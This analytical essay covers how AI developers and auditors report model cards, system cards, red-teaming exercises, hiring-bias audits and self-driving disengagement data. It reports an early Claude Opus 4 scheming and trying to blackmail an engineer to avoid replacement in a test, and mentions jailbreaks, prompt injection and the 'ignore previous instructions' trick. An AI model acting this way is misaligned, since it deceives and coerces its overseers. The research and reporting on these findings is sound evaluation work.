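The developers of the most capable models used the format differently. OpenAI had published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, but the one for GPT-4, in March 2023, became the pattern for large language models. About 60 pages long, it compared an early version of GPT-4 with the version OpenAI launched after safety training, and drew on tests by more than 50 outside experts. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at doing so. However, the center did not have the final version of the model and could not do further training to draw out the model's abilities.

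OpenAI published less about how it had built the model. GPT-4's technical report withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power and the construction of its training data, citing competition and safety. Researchers could now read much more about what the model might do wrong, but had much less information to explain it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, shows how far the two formats had diverged.

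| Part of the 2019 template | What the template asks for | What the GPT-5 card contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Names of the models and of the router that chooses between them, but no size or architecture |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses the model is unsuitable for | No separate part |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and conditions that may affect results | No separate part |
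| Metrics | Why the developer chose each measure, and how uncertain it is | A short explanation beside each test, often with no margin of error |
| Evaluation data | Which datasets the developer used and why, ideally public ones | Public benchmarks and OpenAI's private test sets |
| Training data | As much detail as for evaluation data, or at least how groups are represented | A general description of the sources |
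| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Mostly overall rates, though one knowledge test has scores by language |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | Much longer sections on risks and safeguards |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice on use | Caveats beside individual tests |

Most of the GPT-5 card covers topics that the 2019 template does not. OpenAI tested whether users could get around the model's safeguards, whether the model deceived them, and whether it could help with biological weapons, hacking or AI research. Outside testers, including the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and government institutes in Britain and the United States, examined the model or its safeguards. OpenAI had also set levels of dangerous capability in advance. It had no definitive evidence that the model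 reached its "High" level for biology, but applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. The template has an entry for "decision thresholds", but this refers to the score at which a program labels a face as smiling, not to a standard for releasing the program.

In terms of the eight guarantees, the system card added a threshold fixed in advance and some independence for the tester, but it dropped most of the breakdown by group and often omits the margins of error that the smile detector's card included. Part of the loss is understandable, because a smile detector does one task and its developers can list the groups of people it will be used on, whereas a chatbot receives almost any request from almost anyone.

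The intended reader also changed. The 2019 card was for people deciding whether a model suited a particular job, or wondering how it would treat people like them. A system card is mainly for readers judging whether the company should have released the model. The GPT-5 card covers biological weapons in detail, but a hospital choosing a chatbot for elderly patients would learn little from it about how well the model serves people over 80.

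### Late, short and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published that May, had about 120 pages. Six pages leave little room to describe how testers ran a series of dangerous-capability tests, and even less for a reader to judge whether they tried hard enough, though page counts are a crude measure and Mitchell and colleagues thought two pages enough for a narrow model. Google said that it had done the safety testing and would publish more once the model was no longer experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

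OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This is a reasonable argument for a shorter report, since a model that is weaker than its predecessors in every dangerous respect needs less testing, but readers needed test results to confirm that GPT-4.1 was such a model. With both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, the developer's own label ("experimental" or "not frontier") determined what outsiders could see and when.

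Missing results are far more common among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of these models (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. Only nine (1.1%) had one by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for that particular model.

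The companies may have run tests privately, so the count measures what they publish rather than how carefully they test. The 857 releases from nine companies also probably include many minor variants, which matter less than a flagship model. The figure for results by launch day is perhaps more informative, because several of these companies publish models that anyone can download and keep, and they can't recall the copies if a bad test result arrives a month later.

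### Writing a report against a launch date

Requiring model cards before release, the usual remedy for late ones, can lead to rushed work. Launches are complicated and companies hurry to complete them, so staff are under heavy pressure to finish anything that could cause a delay, even if they have to do it badly. Each new disclosure that a government or company requires at launch adds to that pressure and takes safety researchers away from other work at the busiest time.

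The launch may also be too late to inform the public. By then employees have often been using the model for some time, and it could already have caused harm inside the company or been stolen. A rule tied to launches also implies that an unreleased model is safe. If a company's internal models were a year ahead of its public ones, release reports would not cover the systems that mattered most.

A fixed schedule would avoid some of this. Companies could report every quarter, or within a month of each release, and include any internal model that was much more capable than the public ones and had been in use longer than a set period. They could delay publication by a few months to protect commercial plans. But a model could then do damage before any report on it appeared. Readers would be relying on results from an earlier model, which is acceptable only if progress is gradual and the company's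 safeguards are strong enough for the models it might build over the next six months or so. If progress speeds up, companies would have to report more often and would be rushed again. Tying reports to launches also has a practical advantage, because companies already test models and write cards then, and a new routine might be hard to establish.

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company, and complained of this kind of haste in an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he left. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He added that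 he and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had the chance even to consider big changes. In longer passages quoted by TechCrunch and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argues that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, and thought that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

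OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company does pause training or hold back models when it needs to, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. According to Constantin, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives his reply some support. But a company can act on a failed test and still leave its staff too little time to look for problems that the tests miss, and Robinson's account is closer to this second problem. The passages that TechCrunch quoted contain no claim that the safety reports are inaccurate.

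Questions about a model's safeguards can remain unsettled at launch, as they did for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. After six hours of expert red teaming, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. The article concludes that nobody outside the company knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI's own testing is some evidence of a fix, but weaker evidence than a second attempt by the team that found the jailbreak would have been.

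### What the cards have made public

Companies have also used cards to disclose facts they might have preferred to keep quiet. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic wrote that it had since largely fixed the problem. The same card reported that in a test set in a fictional company, the model often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible for replacing it. A company that wrote its card purely as advertising would have left out both findings. Much of what outsiders know about evaluation awareness also comes from system cards.

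Publication also lets outsiders find faults. Researchers could compare how developers count "zero successes" only because the developers had published those counts. A card can also show change over time if the developer updates it. The second example in the 2019 proposal covered two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but a later one did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that teams required to write such a card for every release might catch these biases sooner.

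The developer still chooses what goes in a model card. A striking disclosure shows that the company was willing to publish one piece of bad news, but readers can't tell from it how much other bad news there was. Readers are probably still better off with the card, because without it investors and customers would rely on launch posts, which tend to be shorter and carry fewer caveats.

### Proposed repairs

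*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper, 2025), one of several attempts to improve the format, proposes that every evaluation report also describe the conditions of the evaluation. It lists six things to disclose: who the evaluators were, what they covered, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports it examined omitted important context, such as evaluators' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. An audit card for GPT-5.5 would have had to state which configuration AISI tested and which it did not.

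*EvalCards* (2025), by Dhar and colleagues, proposes a short, standard disclosure to accompany a model's evaluation scores. It aims to fix three problems: other teams often can't reproduce the scores, non-specialists struggle to understand them, and regulators can't easily use them. For BBQ, a disclosure that named the exact metric would make it harder to present scores on the unambiguous questions as a bias result.

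A separate proposal with a similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), addresses the problem of multiple audiences. It combines a reporting format with data from the test runs and information about the benchmarks, and displays the result differently for different types of reader. This could help a good deal, because a customer could see a short summary and a researcher could open the same entry and find the number of attempts. The customer's version might still omit the denominator or the margin of error, as the marketer's "0%" did, but the shared data makes the omission easy to catch.

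*Evaluation Cards* deliberately allows developers to complete only part of its standard. Experience on Hugging Face suggests that many will skip the optional parts, since fewer than one in five model cards there had anything on limitations. To make such gaps visible, the paper proposes a tool that continuously tracks what developers report. This may shame a company that cares about its reputation with researchers, but it will probably have less effect on one that publishes no safety results. For those companies, the more relevant change is that California and the European Union now require some developers to report when they release a model.

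## Red teaming: from finding flaws to proving that testing was done

Developers often report how many people attacked a model before its release and for how many hours. These figures don't establish that the model is safe, though readers may take them as evidence that it is. A successful attack shows that a flaw exists, but failed attacks can't show that none remains, because the next tester may try something new. Even a long run of failures gives only an upper bound on the success rate of attacks of the same kind.

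Red teaming also cannot show how common failures are. To measure a failure rate, testers need a defined set of prompts, such as a random sample of real conversations, and must count how many produce failures. A red teamer instead looks for weak points and changes tactics after each attempt. Suppose one tries 200 phrasings of a forbidden request and only the last one works, but it works reliably. The flaw then appears in 0.5% of the tester's attempts, every time someone copies the last phrasing, and never for a user who doesn't ask for anything forbidden.

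### From war games to chatbots

The ideas behind red teaming are centuries old, and the US military was using the name by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). In Cold War exercises, a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for people who try to break into a network as a real attacker would. They reported mainly to the organisation they had attacked, which wanted to fix its weaknesses before an enemy found them. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the vulnerabilities they know of.

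AI developers took the term "red teaming" from computer security and changed the practice. After a large public contest in 2023, CSET pointed out that the contestants had typed prompts rather than broken into anything, so the exercise was closer to stress-testing software. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for testing with hostile prompts. A traditional red team might also try to steal the model or get at the data the model can access. A security manager who reads that a company has red-teamed its model may wrongly assume that someone tested the company's defences against theft.

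### The DEF CON contest

The 2023 contest took place at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The nonprofit SeedAI flew in 220 students to take part. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 challenges, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

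The organisers first planned the event for hackers, then reshaped it for the companies and the White House. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, companies lost interest after the release of ChatGPT, when people were already embarrassing them with screenshots of bad answers. Friends inside the companies understood the idea, but the lawyers and communications staff did not, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then took an interest because the contest fitted its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the companies came back. The final agreement required the organisers to hide which model came from which company and to wait six months before disclosing flaws. They also matched every challenge to principles in the Blueprint.

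A participant succeeded by producing a single conversation that matched the wording of a challenge. The "Bad math" challenge required only that the model get a calculation wrong. Other challenges called for more judgment, such as getting a model to assert that one group of people is less "valuable" than another. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and human graders accepted or rejected them. At a rehearsal at Howard University, one organiser had lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions, and the team concluded that more than one person should decide final grades.

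*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, reports 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, although these counts work out at 42.3%. The rate is much lower as a share of all conversations (about 15%) or of all exchanges (roughly 3%, if participants wrote half of the 164,208 messages).

The published success rates used submissions as the denominator. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives rates of 76% for faulty maths and 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. These rates measure how often graders agreed with participants who thought they had succeeded, so the 76% does not mean that chatbots got three-quarters of their sums wrong. The article also says that the organisers sifted through 2,702 submissions, which leaves out the 3,682 that the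 graders rejected.

The contest did produce a useful discovery. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a familiar trick, failed in all 580 attempts, but asking a question with a false premise often worked. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the chatbot accepted the premise and described the country's large iron ore reserves. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs.

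The organisers published a full report in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its executive summary. Outsiders could not tell whose safeguards had worked, because the data had no vendor labels and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had added extra layers of protection. Employees of Google and Cohere, which both supplied models, helped write the report, and all the partners saw it before publication, though it describes its analysis as independent. The organisers also released the conversations for other researchers to study, which few company red teams do.

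On 29 August 2023, while the organisers were still analysing the results, Mislove (2023) announced "a few immediate takeaways" in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, on behalf of OSTP, which had helped design the challenges. The main one was that outside red teaming can be an effective way to identify new AI risks. By then the contest had shown that thousands of people could attack commercial models in public and find faults, but the analysis had yet to establish whether those faults were new to the companies. Mislove also expected the data to show how well the companies' different protections had worked, but the missing labels made this very hard to determine.

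The contest succeeded as public education, which required much weaker evidence because people learn that chatbots make things up by watching one do it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, describes public education as one of red teaming's main uses, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*. The study's other main observation is that red teaming can do more good while developers are still shaping a system than after they have built it.

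### A definition in an executive order

Two months after Mislove's post, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times. It defined the practice as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, and added that testers often work under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. According to the order, dedicated teams usually do this work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations or risks of misuse.

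The DEF CON contest fits this definition, but so would three employees spending an afternoon typing rude questions from a list. The order did not specify who should test a model, for how long, with what access, or what the developer must do about the results. It left those matters to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was to write what the order called "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" (quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). When NIST asked for comments, even companies with experience of red teaming wanted concrete guidance.

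The definition also did not match the order's purpose for testing, which was to ensure safety before release. It describes a search for flaws, which cannot ensure safety on its own. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their red-team results to the government, so the reader was now an official deciding whether the results were cause for concern. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. European law still requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing.

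### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues wanted to know what people who claimed to be red teaming had actually done. They used public reports and news stories to study six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON contest.

| What varied | Range across the six exercises |
| --- | --- |
| Goals | From one danger, such as risks to national security, to any "harmful" behaviour |
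| Testers | Chosen experts, crowdworkers or conference visitors, and other language models |
| Access | Mostly the ordinary interface, though some experts had a version without safeguards |
| Time | About 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowds, and six or seven months for two of the company efforts |
| Reporting | Three published examples of harmful output, and one of these released all 38,961 attacks |

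These choices affected what the testers found. Testers with under an hour kept to topics where attacks came easily, so harder ones may have gone untested. Internal teams have a conflict of interest that may stop them from ever recommending against a release, and outside teams, which might do so, usually have no power to block it. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold the model, but the sample was built from public reports, which would be unlikely to include a model that a company quietly shelved after red teaming. A more serious problem is that readers often could not tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found.

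The 104 research papers varied just as much. Feffer and colleagues sorted them by whether people broadly agree that the harm studied is a harm. They found that 69 dealt only with contested harms such as hate speech, 19 only with agreed ones such as leaks of private data, 14 with both and two with neither. In 20 papers people wrote the attacks by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used a search procedure that keeps altering a prompt until the model fails, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as poor support for some languages. In some papers the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data.

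Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater", because a company can say it has done red teaming without saying what it found or fixed. They think the method has some use. In all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and they acknowledge that companies may do better work in private. They object to what outsiders are asked to infer from the public descriptions, and the evidence supports that objection.

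As a remedy, they offer a list of questions for before, during and after an exercise. At a minimum, they want each report to give the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and which other evaluations the model went through. Red teaming normally has no threshold fixed in advance, and setting goals beforehand would bring it closer to having one.

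### An exercise without a report

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage red-teaming exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised in 2024. The first stage was part of a NIST pilot programme called ARIA and took place online, open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers.

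The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for the second stage, held in October at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies had submitted products for attack, whose abilities included generating video and answering questions about documents. The testers were asked to find vulnerabilities and to judge whether NIST's own list of generative AI risks helped in finding them. This design was better than the DEF CON contest's in at least two ways, because the testers had proved their skill and the sponsor had invited criticism of its own framework.

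Wired revealed in August 2025 that the results had never been published. Around 40 testers had found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team had written a report documenting its exploits, which was never published. The participant adds that this was January 2025, the month the presidency changed hands, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The timing makes a political explanation plausible, but the public accounts of the motive are second-hand.

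In October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues still called the second stage's sponsor an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and described the design without listing the findings. The companies may well have learned what was wrong with their products, but everyone else had to rely on Wired's story, which described some of the failures, including misinformation, leaked personal data and help with cyberattacks. It also reported that the testers found some categories in NIST's list of risks too poorly defined to be useful in practice. Other developers would have needed the full report to judge how serious the 139 attacks were and how many were variations on one trick.

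### Counting testers and hours

Companies also publish large numbers about red teaming, usually to show how much effort they put in. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says, in its section on safeguards against biological risk, that the company completed "5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners like the CAISI and UK AISI", the American and British government testing bodies. A reader would naturally conclude that experts, many of them from governments, had spent 5,000 hours testing the model for biological weapons risks.

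According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), however, the total of more than 5,000 hours covers all the red-teaming campaigns, including those on violent attacks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. More than 400 outside testers and experts took part, averaging about 12 hours each. The card states the hours for only two of the efforts on biological risk, and they add up to about 460.

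| Who attacked the GPT-5 reasoning model | Stated effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 people with defence, intelligence or police backgrounds | No hours given | They judged it safer than the older model o3 in 65.1% of blind comparisons |
| Two groups testing prompt injection | Two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| 19 biologists looking for jailbreaks | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with information useful for a weapon |
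| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours | Partial weaknesses, but no complete jailbreak with high-quality answers |
| Participants on the Gray Swan platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports (0.98%), in six groups |
| Britain's AISI | No hours given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every safeguard |

The last row matters most, and OpenAI left it out of the launch post. AISI had access to prototype safeguards and to information that OpenAI does not publish, and it found a way past every layer. OpenAI wrote that it was patching the hole, and that anyone building such an attack in practice would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account. That is a reasonable defence, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the finding in the system card. But customers who read only the launch post saw AISI's name used as reassurance without learning what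 AISI had found.

The comparison also shows why hours are a poor measure of how thorough a search was. According to OpenAI, its monitoring system would have blocked the three most useful answers that the biologists obtained in 380 hours. With better access, AISI got past that system. When AISI later tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A reader can tell from a total of 5,000 hours that OpenAI spent money on testing and let outsiders take part, but not how skilled the testers were, which dangers received most of the time, or how many flaws remain.

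A measure of testing effort is more informative when reported with a result. The biologists needed about 8.2 hours for each possible jailbreak and about 127 for each one that produced useful information, which gives a rough idea of how much work an attack might take. These figures could still mislead, because the testers shared their discoveries in a group chat, half of them had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it without repeating the work.

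OpenAI's blind comparisons gave readers a baseline and a stated uncertainty, which red teaming usually lacks. Testers talked to GPT-5 and o3 side by side without knowing which was which, then rated which answers were safer. The card's 95% confidence interval for how often testers rated GPT-5 safer is 63.7% to 66.5% in the attack-planning campaign and 53.2% to 66.9% in a similar campaign on biological weapons. These results support the claim that the testers found GPT-5 safer than o3, but they don't show whether either model was safe enough.

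### Comparable results and open-ended search

Others have tried to make red-team results comparable by fixing the targets. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON in 2024 in which 495 hackers attacked a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, and testers had to show that the behaviour was statistically likely to recur. A panel that included OLMo's safety staff then decided whether to change the documentation and pay a bounty. The exercise therefore had a defined construct, and outsiders could get the model card corrected. However, defining flaws this way also gives developers a reason to keep their model cards vague, because behaviour is less likely to violate a card that makes few specific claims.

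In March 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest. Over a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 specific harmful actions, and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). Because every model was tested on the same actions and participants did not know which model was which, the organisers could compare models far more fairly than at DEF CON in 2023. The overall success rate of 3.4% still depends on how skilled the participants were, how much they learned over the month, and which targets they thought would win them a share of the $171,800 in prizes.

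Singapore has measured how long testers take to achieve a first successful attack. In one example from IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), testers attacking in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract a secret phrase, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. One example can't establish a general gap between the languages, but most readers will easily understand the measure, and it links the testers' effort to a result.

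The case against standardising red teaming is that it is valuable because nobody has specified in advance what to look for. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) draws on Microsoft's experience and concludes that human testers are crucial, that many harms are hard to measure, and that developers will never finish making AI safe. At DEF CON in 2022, according to AI Village's recap, a visitor who wanted to demonstrate gender bias asked an image generator for "good nurses" and got sexual images. A standard list of attacks would probably not have included such an innocent request, though a child could easily have typed it.

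Open-ended instructions don't guarantee a wide search. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time and vague instructions kept returning to the same easy topics. A crowd with both open-ended instructions and ample time might search more widely, but the researchers didn't come across one.

Evaluators can use free search and fixed tests in turn. Kennedy and colleagues report that Singapore's first challenge, in 2024, produced data for building new benchmarks. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* quotes a similar argument from OpenAI, that "every new issue found can become a reusable test", and responds that the company should also disclose how it acts on what red teams find. Free search suits developers who have to fix a model, while regulators and customers who have to compare models are better served by a fixed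 test. The fixed test will lose its value as developers train against it, so the search for new flaws has to continue.

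## Two earlier mandates: hiring-bias audits and self-driving reports

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. California and the US government were already requiring reports on self-driving cars by then. Neither mandate covers general AI models, but both have run long enough for researchers to count companies' filings and check which conclusions they support.

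### What a New York audit measures

Local Law 144, which New York City enacted in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the method. The auditor groups applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then calculates the share of each group's applicants that the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

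Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer must publish the 0.75 but can keep using the tool unless another discrimination law prevents it. The law also doesn't require a margin of error. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the tool might be treating women much worse than men or slightly better. Readers can calculate this interval themselves because the employer must publish the number of applicants in each group.

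The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that selected applicants by lottery, each with a 35% chance, would score close to 1 over thousands of applicants while predicting nothing about job performance. (With only 100 men and 100 women, luck would put the ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time.) One of the department's worked examples gives three tables of impact ratios for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", but the rule never requires the employer to define culture fit or show that it predicts anything. The law therefore clearly defines one construct, unequal selection, but doesn't address the construct validity of the score that decides who gets an interview.

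In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 hiring-bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Auditors may use test data if there is too little data from real applicants, and some of them made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits did not measure how the tool treats people.

For tools that score applicants, the required measure is the share of each group above the median score. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is the ratio of interview rates, which is 2/18, or 0.11.

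The law did require things that voluntary reporting often lacks. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, although the employer still hires the auditor. Audits must also report results for combinations of groups, which the 2019 model card proposal recommended but most developers left out. In another of the department's examples, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and give the group's numbers. This is statistically sensible, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a published ratio.

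Missing data is a bigger problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they assigned all the unknown applicants to one group at a time. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 30 in 150 and their ratio to 0.5. If it selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.33. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

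Companies used the audits as reassurance despite gaps like these. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. A customer would probably read either statement as a finding that the tool is fair, which the law doesn't require auditors to establish.

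### Why a missing audit is not a violation

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer judges whether its use meets this test, so one company may need an audit while another using the same tool does not. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers can properly say that the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

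Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

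The data don't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, put the report somewhere the students didn't look, or commissioned an audit and then withheld it. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

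Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The maximum penalty for not posting an audit is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio of 0.75 could be used as evidence in such a case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may explain why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In the later and larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are closer than they look because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and both leave out unpublished audits.

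The city did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Those would help more than reading posted audits more closely, which can't identify employers who should have posted one and didn't.

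### Disengagements and crashes

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles the cars had driven themselves and how often the self-driving system had "disengaged". A disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that the test driver had to take over for safety. With both figures, readers could easily calculate each company's disengagement rate and rank the companies.

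Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the reports could not support such a ranking. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had presented them as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and the reports left out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states.

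| | Suburban roads | City centre | All roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 9 disengagements in 90,000 miles | 10 in 10,000 | 19 in 100,000 |
| Company B | 1 in 20,000 | 40 in 80,000 | 41 in 100,000 |

Company B's rate is half of Company A's on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because it tests mostly in the city. Ranking companies by overall rate would reward them for avoiding difficult streets. It would also reward test drivers for taking over late, which is dangerous.

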